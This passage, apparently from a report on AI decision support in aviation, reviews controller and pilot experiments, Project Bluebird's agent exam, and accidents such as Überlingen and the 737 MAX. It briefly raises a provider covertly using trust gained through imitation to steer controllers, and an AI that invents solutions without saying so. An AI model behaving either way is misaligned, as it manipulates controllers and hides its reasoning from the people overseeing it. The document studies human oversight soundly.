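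The MAHALO project, part of the European research programme for modernising air traffic management (SESAR), studied the same questions with machine learning. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two years of work on how machine learning affects human performance when controllers detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft.

In the main experiment, which Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Faulty data reduced the final sample to 32. Four to six weeks later, an AI system gave them three kinds of advice:

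- personal advice that imitated the individual controller
- group advice based on how the controllers in the sample usually solved the conflict
- optimised advice that ignored their preferences, kept the aircraft apart and deviated as little as possible from the planned route

The display also varied, showing the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of the unsafe headings and speeds, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

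The kind of advice affected how far the controllers accepted it, agreed with it and found it similar to their own solution. Separation distance was especially important for the optimised advice, which controllers responded to better when it aimed for a distance close to the margin they preferred. A controller who likes to leave eight miles between two aircraft may understandably reject a safe optimised turn that would leave six. The designer could let her set the margin, which would address the disagreement without requiring the tool to copy everything else she does.

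The experiment recorded how controllers changed the advice as well as whether they accepted it. A controller could adjust the proposed turn by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, change its altitude instead or, in Sweden, reject the advice altogether. Regulators should ask for the same detail in trials of the conflict tool. A small heading correction shows that the controller engaged with the proposal, but a log with only two categories would have to count it as agreement or refusal.

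The project did not have enough data to train a reliable model of each controller, so the researchers constructed personalised advice from patterns in each controller's earlier choices. The experiment therefore tested how controllers respond to this advice, but did not show that a machine could learn to give it in a real control room.

Westin and colleagues varied the style of the advice and the amount of explanation, but not whether the advice was right. Every controller saw two traffic situations nine times each, and the simulator paused after every response for ratings. These choices are sensible for studying acceptance, but they leave open whether personalised advice or a fuller explanation would help a controller catch a wrong turn in the advice while the rest of her traffic kept moving.

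Imitation could make wrong advice harder to catch, because a controller has less reason to check a proposal in her own style. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust independently of how well they perform. Yet the Swedish follow-up suggests introducing a tool with closely matched advice and then, as trust grows, moving gradually towards solutions that may be better than the controller's own. A provider could defend this as training if it told the controllers. Doing it secretly would come close to the manipulation EASA wants to ban, because the provider would be using trust gained through imitation to get controllers to accept different advice.

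### Which skills fade

The best-known experiment on pilots' skills found more problems with their thinking than with their handling of the aircraft. Inside Science describes how Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, switched off parts of the automation, introduced failures and graded the pilots' flying. The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task.

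The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 1998 Australian report in which 43% of pilots surveyed said their manual flying skills had declined after they moved to aircraft with advanced technology. They may have been right, but a training department that relied on such a survey would schedule more hand-flying and could miss the weaknesses that Casner's team found in other skills.

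That team tested each pilot during only one period of their career, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but cannot prove that automation weakened them. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The link with wandering thoughts is also only a correlation. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test the same people before they started using the automation and again over the following years, preferably alongside colleagues who kept working without it.

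The finding still bears on ET-08, EASA's objective on de-skilling, because a controller's work is almost entirely mental. If pilots' thinking skills fade sooner than their handling skills, a controller's ability to find a safe turn without the tool may be especially vulnerable. The provider should test whether controllers can predict traffic and resolve conflicts with the tool switched off, since with it on they can issue correct instructions without working them out.

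Training should cover the automation itself as well as the skills it replaces. Bender (2025), a study of how pilots rely on automation and learn to use it, suggests dedicated lessons on automation concepts and more consistent teaching by instrument flight instructors. Such lessons might help pilots understand what a system is doing, but given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings, an airline should not assume that they will also eliminate automation bias.

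### Which criteria have experimental support

Experiments give the strongest support to the criterion that people must be able to detect the system's errors. Skitka compared people with and without an aid on the same events and found a large difference. Research on pilots makes it unlikely that expertise removes the problem. It is still uncertain how often a particular group of controllers would miss a particular tool's errors. Frequent failures in a simulator probably make people more alert than they would be at work, while low stakes may make them less careful, and the two effects may not cancel out.

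Skill retention also has good support, though less of it comes from direct measurement. The meta-analysis shows that the more the automation does, the less well people recover when it breaks down, and Casner's study of pilots shows which skills to test. Neither shows how often controllers should practise, so the interval in a training plan is a guess until someone measures it. The provider should shorten the interval if controllers do badly in their practice sessions.

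The case for explanations rests more on plausibility. The Swedish trainees felt they understood the advice better with the fuller display, but the trial included no wrong advice. An applicant who wants credit for an explanation under EXP-12 should therefore have to show that controllers reject more wrong proposals with the explanation than without it.

None of these experiments varied how long people had to respond to an AI system's advice, so they do not show how much time a controller needs. But the argument for giving controllers enough time rests on arithmetic, as in the case of the 60-second override, and hardly on psychology. Experiments are needed to measure how long an override takes in heavy traffic, and how much longer it takes a controller who has let the tool resolve conflicts for a year.

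## What have trials and interviews with controllers and pilots found?

Project Bluebird, the UK partnership behind the assurance case study, has given AI agents an adapted version of the exam that trainee controllers sit. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They designed it because they think academic researchers have simplified air traffic control too much for their results to apply to the real job. They say controllers' current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them. A tool that proposes turns would go beyond current practice.

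### An exam for software

NATS, the air traffic provider in the partnership, gives its new trainees a five-month course called Area Basic. Trainees study subjects such as weather and aircraft performance in the classroom and work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector, giving spoken instructions to people who play the pilots. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt the exercises in a digital twin, a computer model of UK airspace. The agents could practise on the training exercises as often as their developers liked, but the researchers kept the exam exercises hidden.

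To check the digital twin, the researchers replayed instructions that trainees had given in the college's simulator and compared the flight paths. The average horizontal error in the three exam exercises was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles, which is small compared with the 5 miles that controllers must keep between aircraft. In the worst of the three, about 8% of aircraft strayed further than the instructors thought acceptable. The researchers checked each of those aircraft to make sure that no conflict had appeared or disappeared.

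Each agent ran the sector alone for three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded four competencies on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gave reasons in a written report:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, by methods that would still keep them apart if no further instruction came
- **Controlling:** giving accurate, timely instructions that suit the aircraft's performance
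- **Planning:** anticipating future traffic and conflicts
- **Coordination:** delivering each aircraft to the next sector as agreed

A certified assessor then considered the reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Candidates must get a satisfactory mark in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. An isolated slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw may.

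Since the marks depend on judgement, Carvell and colleagues also tested whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. That is far better than chance, but low enough to justify having an assessor review each instructor's marks. The instructors were about as consistent on the agents as on the trainees, so an unfamiliar style of controlling did not seem to confuse them.

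### Safe distances, unsafe methods

The two agents are prototypes, and neither learned its behaviour from data. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews, instructors' comments and training material. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft and uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust the paths until they are safe and efficient.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
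|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In January, three of Hawk's aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, one of them so far off that two other sectors were involved. The developers changed Hawk's rules to deal with this and to identify conflicts earlier. In August every aircraft left at the agreed level, and the assessor noted that Hawk was positioning aircraft early to make room for later climbs and descents.

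Neither agent passed on safety, although the assessors noted that aircraft never came too close under either one. For Hawk, they listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. A controller ensures separation by leaving aircraft on paths that stay apart whatever happens next. For example, if one aircraft needs to climb through another's level, the controller can clear it to 1,000 feet below that level and hold it there until the way is free. An agent that lets the aircraft keep climbing and plans to turn it a minute later may also keep the two apart, but only if it gives the next instruction on time and the pilot responds promptly.

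Carvell and colleagues treat the requirement that an agent always ensure separation as a safety standard, but it would also protect the agency of a controller who has to take over. If an agent that meets it breaks down, the aircraft will stay apart while the controller works out what to do. At each of Hawk's six failures, a controller taking over might have faced a conflict with little time left to resolve it. A regulator could test for this by stopping the agent at random moments and counting how often two aircraft would come too close before a controller could understand the situation and act.

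Falcon lost marks partly because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. This could matter more under supervision than in the exam, because a controller who cannot predict an agent's next instruction has to watch it constantly.

### What a pass would leave open

If Hawk had passed, it would have shown competence at the first stage of a controller's training. A human trainee who passes must still take further courses and qualify on a particular sector before controlling it alone.

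The exam is also short. An agent that lost separation at random, twice an hour on average, would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 90 minutes without an incident, so a clean run is poor evidence about rare failures. The same is true for trainees, but examiners have long experience of how people who pass usually go on to perform, and they have no such experience with Hawk. However, software can repeat exercises thousands of times, so the developers could measure how often aircraft come too close across all those runs and leave the instructors to judge technique.

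Hawk's improvement is harder to interpret because its developers revised it after reading the comments on its first attempt, and it seems to have taken the same three exercises again. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating those exercises. New exercises would show how much of it carries over to unfamiliar traffic. The results are even weaker evidence of what AI in general can do, because both agents were prototypes and Hawk's latest attempt dates from August 2025.

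The "human in the loop" in the paper's title is the instructor who marks the agents. No controller could accept, change or reject the agents' instructions, so the exam did not test human oversight. The researchers also left out the communication and human factors competencies. The agents sent their instructions as data, so they never had to notice when a pilot had misheard one. Carvell and colleagues call translating the human factors competency for machines a critical part of their future work.

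To study the person's role, instructors could mark a controller alone, an agent alone and the two working together on comparable versions of the exam. The controller would not be improving the result if the pair did no better than the agent alone, and the agent would be lowering her performance if the pair did worse than she did alone. This comparison becomes more important as agents become more competent, because controllers will have less reason to check their work.

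### How controllers use imperfect tools

Controllers already work with software that makes mistakes. As part of Project Bluebird, Procter and Rouncefield (*Trustworthy AI*, 2025) studied how they do this. They watched controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also spoke with 12 controllers, and with instructors at a national training college, in conversations that averaged about an hour.

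One controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool displayed "were never conflicts", so the skill was in weeding out the false ones. Another thought that 90% of a tool's output was "spot on" and treated the rest with caution after some bad experiences. Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this knowledge of where a tool is reliable. Controllers gain it from their own work and from colleagues on their watch, the group that shares a shift pattern. Watches also differ in how they use the same equipment.

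Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfect to be useful, provided that controllers can recognise its mistakes. This is convincing for the alerts that the controllers described, because a controller can easily spot a false alert by looking at the two aircraft and seeing that they will pass safely. But when the tool misses a conflict, there is no alert to check, and the controller may never learn of the mistake.

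Rare errors are also harder to learn. At 20 proposals an hour, with one in 1,000 wrong, a controller who works 100 hours a month would receive two wrong proposals a month. If there were ten equally common kinds of error, she would encounter each kind about once every five months. Ten controllers who compared notes would together encounter each kind about twice a month. Controllers might therefore learn more about a good AI tool by talking with others on their watch than from their own experience, but only if somebody notices the errors. The provider would also have to tell them what changed in each software update, because a retrained model could fail in different situations.

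Interviews and observation are good ways to discover such habits, but they do not show how accurate the controllers' knowledge is. The "90%" figure was one person's impression, and the students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid's reliability by a wide margin. A provider could test this knowledge by showing controllers recorded situations, asking where they expect the tool to be wrong, and comparing their answers with its actual errors.

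### Trust in colleagues, qualifications and tools

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, extend the account to people and institutions. They again draw on observation in two UK operations rooms and interviews with an unstated number of controllers. Both papers come from the same research project, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

Controllers adjust to each other much as they adjust to tools. They use shortcuts with an experienced colleague whose style they know, and leave some agreements about handing over aircraft unspoken. They work more cautiously with someone newly qualified and make their intentions explicit. Controllers have a minimum level of trust in any qualified colleague, even one they have never worked with, and experience of working together raises or lowers it.

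An exam such as Project Bluebird's could provide the same starting point for an agent, but it leaves out much of the teamwork. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers keep track of how busy their colleagues are and time their requests accordingly. In the exam, the researchers fixed the agreements between sectors in advance, and the agents did not have to negotiate with a neighbour to resolve conflicts. An agent could pass and still propose a change that requires phoning a colleague who is too busy to answer.

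With tools, controllers protect their own judgement in four ways:

- They remember the unusual cases in which a tool tends to mislead.
- They use what they know about how it works.
- They compare it with other tools when in doubt.
- They follow their training, which tells them never to rely on tools alone.

Some of these methods would work less well with AI. Controllers could learn the main rules Hawk follows, but they could hardly do the same with a neural network. Comparing two tools also helps little if both use the same outdated flight plan.

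Procter and Rouncefield inferred from the controllers' descriptions of their work what people would need to remain decision-makers alongside an agent. Controllers would have to understand the agent's behaviour well enough to judge whether its actions are appropriate. The interface should help them adjust their trust as they work, so that they don't have to do all the adapting themselves. They would also need training in the agent's methods and limits, and regular practice at controlling traffic themselves. These conditions are sensible, but it would be worth asking controllers directly which ones they would insist on.

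Practice matters most if the agent runs the sector and the controller steps in only when she disagrees. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector. If the regulator counted time spent supervising an agent, a controller could stay qualified for years while rarely resolving a conflict herself. The rule would protect her skills only if it required some hours without the agent.

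### Assistants in simulators and aircraft

HAIKU, the European project behind the assistants COMBI and ISA, worked on four operational uses of AI: diversions, runway sequencing, support for a single pilot in an emergency, and an AI manager for drones and air taxis over cities. Kirwan and colleagues reviewed ISA, the tower assistant, with designers, AI developers and people who had used the prototype. The review team judged its alerts "pretty clear", although some participants missed the arrows. Users were unsure what some levels of explanation were for.

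The team worked through scenarios step by step and found problems that a test of the model's accuracy could have missed. If a flying school sends up an aircraft without notice, the aircraft appears on the radar but ISA does not automatically add it to the sequence. The controller then has to create a record by hand and fit the aircraft in, just when the traffic has become less predictable. Shift changes are also awkward because the incoming controller may have to judge a sequence that ISA is already revising, so the team recommended adding ISA to the handover checklist. These findings are useful for designers, but they come from a review and do not measure how often controllers make good decisions.

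HAIKU's assistant for startled pilots tries to restore their ability to decide instead of proposing a decision. *FOCUS*, a 2024 paper on the prototype, explains that the assistant slowly varies the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing and draws attention to information the pilot may have missed. Five professional pilots tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator, in two scenarios designed to startle them, and welcomed it. Their response is a fair reason to keep developing the assistant, but to show that it supports judgement, the researchers would have to compare what pilots notice with and without it, including when it highlights the wrong instrument.

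The CODA project developed adaptive software that predicts a controller's mental state to improve how the two work together. The Technical University of Madrid reports lower workload, stress and fatigue. Controllers also gave positive feedback on their awareness of the situation and on how the system divided the tasks. The evidence came from a workshop, a small simulation and a further exercise with controllers. The concept is still at an early stage, having moved from level 1 to level 2 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness.

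Lower workload can help or harm a person's agency. A controller with fewer routine tasks may have more time to think about a difficult conflict, but her workload would also fall if the software did that thinking for her. In the laboratory experiments, more automation generally went with lower workload and poorer awareness. CODA's researchers could tell the two cases apart by pausing the simulation and asking controllers where the aircraft are and what will happen next, rather than relying on how aware the controllers feel.

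*DARWIN*, a project summary from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that flight trials confirmed that a digital co-pilot can reduce pilots' workload, improve their awareness and "safely support" future flights with a single pilot. Trials in real aircraft are valuable because they include radio traffic, weather and motion. They are less suited to proving that flying with one pilot is safe, because that requires testing emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to produce in flight.

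Another DLR study used a design that other researchers could copy. Pilots faced three flight situations, each once with and once without an assistant called AIR-DA, while researchers recorded where the pilots directed their attention (DLR, 2025). *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that 21 commercial pilots took part. Comparing each pilot with and without the assistant avoids differences in skill between groups. Recording attention lets researchers check whether pilots who say they monitored the assistant actually looked at it.

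Results may also depend on who takes part. Stanford University (2026) describes an AI system for diagnosing emergencies that researchers tested in a simulator and then in a Learjet 25 with US Air Force test pilots. Test pilots are very good at finding faults in new equipment, so their responses may be a poor guide to how an airline pilot would treat the system's advice after two uneventful years of using it.

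### Liking a tool and accepting a role

Pilots' associations are warier than the pilots who tried FOCUS. The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) state their joint position in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). They accept that AI can strengthen decision-making and safety oversight, but say it must support pilots, not replace them, and people must keep full control and accountability. In the full paper, published by IFALPA, they warn that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses.

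The two reactions are compatible because pilots in a simulator judge whether an assistant helps them with the task, while an association also considers how airlines will use it. A pilot may welcome help after a sudden shock and still object if the airline uses the same assistant to justify removing the second pilot. Developers should therefore not present positive feedback on a tool as agreement to the staffing changes it makes possible.

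People's accounts of their own checking also need to be treated with care. The UK controllers are trained never to rely on tools alone, and they probably try to follow that training. But the pilots in Mosier's experiment sincerely remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there. Carvell and colleagues tested agents without a supervising controller, and Procter and Rouncefield studied controllers who were not working with agents, so neither approach can show how often a working controller would catch an agent's mistake.

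### Testing the claim that the pilot decides

Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, the developer of the cockpit system FOR-DEC AI, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Many suppliers are likely to make the same claim. FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists in EASA's first "AI Olympics", held at its conference in September 2026. Developers entered by filling in a questionnaire, EASA considered only the first 50 entries, and conference attendees voted for the medals. Reaching the final therefore indicated interest in the product but did not show how crews use it.

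FOR-DEC is an established method for making decisions in the cockpit. The letters stand for facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. In *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, a brochure for potential investors, Kairós Aeroespacial promises a system that guides crews through these steps with real-time analysis, for example when there is smoke in the cockpit. The company says it validated the system in an Airbus A350 simulator, but gives no results.

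The brochure describes the decision step as selecting the "optimal response strategy" but does not specify who selects it. Even if the captain always does, the software can influence each of the three earlier steps. A convincing test would therefore include errors at different steps.

| Step | Error planted in the simulator | Sign that the crew are still deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The fuel figure is ten minutes old | They notice that it disagrees with the fuel gauge |
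| Options | The nearest suitable airport is missing | They add it themselves |
| Risks | The crosswind at one airport appears too low | They question the figure before choosing |
| Decision | The second-best option is at the top of the list | They choose the best one as often as crews without the software |
| Check | The weather worsens but no alert appears | They reopen the decision |

The comparison group should use the ordinary FOR-DEC method without AI, because the method itself may improve decisions. In a hypothetical trial, 20 crews use the software and 20 do not. When the nearest airport is missing from the software's list, 6 of the crews with the software consider it, compared with 15 of those without. The difference is 45 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 73). With that result, the pilots would still be making the final choice, but the software would largely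 have determined which airports they chose between.

Showing that the software has little influence would take more crews. If 15 of the 20 crews in each group considered the airport, the interval would still run from about 27 percentage points worse to 27 points better. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 144 crews in each group. Kairós could need fewer crews if each flew several scenarios, though a crew that has caught one planted error will be looking for the next.

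The trial should also include cases in which the software is right, because crews might make better and faster decisions with it overall. That would be a good reason for an airline to buy it, but it would not prove that the pilot still makes the decisions.

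## Is it always safer to keep the human central, and who answers for failure?

A system can make flights safer while giving the pilot less say in decisions. Regulators have to weigh the safety gain against the pilot's loss of authority, as they have done with older equipment. The systems in the following cases used rules written by engineers, not AI, so the cases show what happens when human and machine authority conflict, but not how often a learned model would be wrong.

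### Two orders at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigator BFU. The aircraft were on crossing paths at the same altitude, and a Swiss controller working alone was responsible for both.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby traffic and tells the crew to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

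Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose crew obeyed TCAS.

The rules gave the Tupolev's crew some reason to hesitate. Albright writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US regulations gave TCAS priority but ICAO's did not address the question. DW reported that European officials cited an ICAO document under which pilots "should follow" TCAS, while Russian officials said they expected their pilots to consider both orders before deciding. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the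 investigators found ICAO's regulations ambiguous. ICAO has since required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

TCAS should have this priority in the last half minute. It measures the distance to the other aircraft directly, while the controller works from radar that updates every few seconds and could not see what TCAS had ordered. Coordination matters even more, because a crew that weighs both orders and picks the controller's may fly into the path of a crew obeying TCAS. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure after such an order, which is to follow it.

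The same reasoning doesn't apply to the minutes before. The investigators criticised Skyguide, the controller's employer, more widely than anyone else, and the company accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. A second controller would probably have separated the aircraft long before TCAS had to act. The designers of TCAS had also relied on both crews obeying it, and they later improved its ability to reverse an order when one crew does the opposite.

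### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX accidents, the automation pushed the nose down when it should not have. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. If the pilots used the electric trim to raise the nose, MCAS could act again five seconds after they stopped. According to Indonesia's 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, the crew countered it more than 20 times.

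The pilots did have an override, two switches that cut electric power to the tail's trim motor. On the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft, another crew met the same fault, used the switches and completed the flight with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then they were flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

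The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The manuals did not describe MCAS. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unexpected movement of the tail, but not to the sensor failure that set off several other alerts at the same time.

The crews therefore had formal authority throughout, and Boeing had counted on them as a safeguard without testing whether they could fill that role under those conditions. In the redesign, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, limited it to one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and made sure pilots could always overpower it by pulling on the control column. The last two changes concern the pilots' ability to decide in practice.

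Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that, after the accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE to address these human questions in safety assessment. By 2025 the industry still had no well-established document on how to check a manufacturer's assumptions about crews. An applicant who assumes that a controller will catch 99% of an AI tool's errors is making the same kind of assumption.

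### Systems that act when people cannot

Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic system that prevents them from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the desert. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up.

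If the system had needed the student's approval, he would almost certainly have died. This is the clearest case against a rule that a person must start every action. But the system's designers took great care to protect the pilot's authority. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions", so preventing the crash came last. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and a pilot who is awake can override it. It takes very few real decisions away from the pilot, because almost no options remain by the time it acts.

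If a pilot collapses, Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself on the radio, lands and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025.

Both pilots were conscious in that emergency. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a Beechcraft King Air with no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. The aircraft's operator said the pilots decided to leave the systems on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored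 the system, ready to take over, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

On this account, the pilots gave up control of the aircraft but kept their agency. They had at least two options that would probably have worked, enough time to compare them, and the ability to change their minds. The operator had reason to describe its crew favourably, but the decision it describes was reasonable.

The system also restricted the pilots. The operator called it "binary (all-or-nothing)", meaning they could fly everything themselves or leave everything to the machine. They could not, for example, let it fly while they alone used the radio. Autoland repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation", which was false. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The tower therefore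 treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio and kept others away. The mistake was harmless in this case, but a system that infers a pilot's condition should still report what it has detected, such as lost cabin pressure, and not present a guess about the pilot as fact.

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. Even if Autoland worked only 5% of the time, it would have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first use. The tests behind its approval are the real evidence. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA approved an emergency autoland system for another aircraft, the PC-12 PRO, in September 2026, so regulators evidently find such evidence convincing. EASA has therefore already allowed a conventional machine to choose an airport and land there without anyone's approval.

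### Who should have the last word

| Case | Time to act | State of the people | Information behind the machine's action | Better last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | 36 seconds after the TCAS order | Alert, with conflicting orders | Direct tracking of the other aircraft | Machine |
| 737 MAX | Several minutes | Alert, facing many alarms | One faulty sensor | Pilots |
| F-16 over Arizona | Seconds | Unconscious | Position and terrain map | Machine |
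| King Air | About 20 minutes or more | Alert, in oxygen masks | Cabin pressure, position and airport data | Pilots, who chose to let the machine fly |

Time explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. MCAS also acted within seconds, and its speed made things worse because its information was false. Giving a machine final authority is safest when a person has no time to act or is unable to, the machine has good independent information, and an unnecessary action would do little harm. An unnecessary pull-up in an F-16 spoils a training run, while an unnecessary nose-down command in a 737 close to the ground may cause a crash.

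*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, similarly links full automation to rapid response, within preset safety limits and with fallback mechanisms. It also distinguishes approving each action from setting a system's goals and limits beforehand. People at ICAO had time to deliberate when they used the second kind of authority to give TCAS priority over air traffic control instructions.

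People have the advantage over automation when nobody foresaw the problem. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases, or roughly a quarter of all the incidents, the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. An aircraft would lose the pilot's ability to handle such malfunctions if its designers removed the pilot and automated only the known emergencies. However, the figures come only from incidents that ended well, so they don't measure how often pilots fail in the same position.

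### What the pilots' associations want

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA say an AI system should present only options, "never a fixed outcome", and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose among them, start any action and be able to override automation that uses the AI's output. The associations also warn regulators against promoting trust in AI as a "branding exercise".

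These conditions suit a choice between diversion airports, but they would be dangerous in the last seconds before a collision. TCAS gives each crew a single order because two crews choosing from lists of options might pick the same direction. The associations are writing about AI and do not propose to change TCAS, but if a future collision-avoidance system used AI, their first condition would forbid the kind of order that ICAO made binding after Überlingen.

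Another passage in their paper is more permissive, limiting AI to the authority of "any normal aircraft system". Autoland is now a normal aircraft system, and it has the authority to land. The associations could reply that engineers can trace Autoland's rules but not a neural network's reasoning. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for an AI version, but a weaker reason to ban one when the pilot is unconscious and cannot use a list of options, however transparent.

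Their argument about creativity is stronger. They expect AI that meets conditions outside its design to stop responding, or to invent a solution without making that clear. The incidents Neogi and colleagues cite support keeping someone on board who can improvise.

Supporters of advanced automation reply that a fixed human role can itself cause deaths. Yi argues in an article for the World Economic Forum that having people approve every AI decision would defeat the point of automation and could create safety risks. Yi would divide decisions into those a machine may make alone, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that a machine makes and people review afterwards.

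Requiring approval can be harmful when a proposal comes late. If 40 seconds remain, the aircraft needs 20 to turn and the spoken instruction takes 10, so the controller has 10 seconds to approve. If the proposal is right, every second beyond that makes the outcome worse. Sometimes no earlier warning is possible, for example because an aircraft has just turned the wrong way, and an automatic instruction might then be safer than a human decision. The developer would have to show that such cases exist and that the tool is reliable in them, and could not use them to justify automatic turns in other situations.

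### One pilot in the cockpit

The dispute over the human role with the most money at stake concerns the second pilot. Manufacturers told EASA that existing automation would allow one pilot to fly long stretches of the cruise while the other slept, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. A more radical proposal, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot fly the aircraft alone from take-off to landing. EASA commissioned a study to test whether each would be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

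The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of their research, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025)). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main problems as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. The researchers also pointed to future "smart cockpit" technology.

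The researchers found that nobody could show that flying with one pilot was equally safe, and aviation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change. They did not prove that one pilot is less safe, or that no future cockpit could make up the difference, so AFM's headline goes too far. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association considered the idea stalled "for the time being", which is closer to the finding. EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

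Emergency automation would add protection on a flight with two alert pilots, but if an airline used it to justify letting one of them sleep, it would be compensating for a risk the airline had just created. Suppose each pilot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming incapacitated during a long cruise. If the causes are unrelated, both become incapacitated on one flight in 10 billion. With one pilot asleep, one flight in 100,000 would have nobody at the controls until that pilot woke up and understood the situation. An automatic system could cover that gap.

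Automation would also help less with cross-checking. A system that can land the aircraft safely after a pilot collapses does not detect when a healthy but tired pilot enters the wrong altitude. A different assistant might detect that error, but its developer would have to compare it with a real second pilot, including one who knows the first pilot is tired.

### Counting the accidents a system prevents

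An AI system that resembled Autoland might qualify for a lower assurance level through the "net safety benefit" in EASA's Proposed Issue 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls this idea "refreshingly optimistic".

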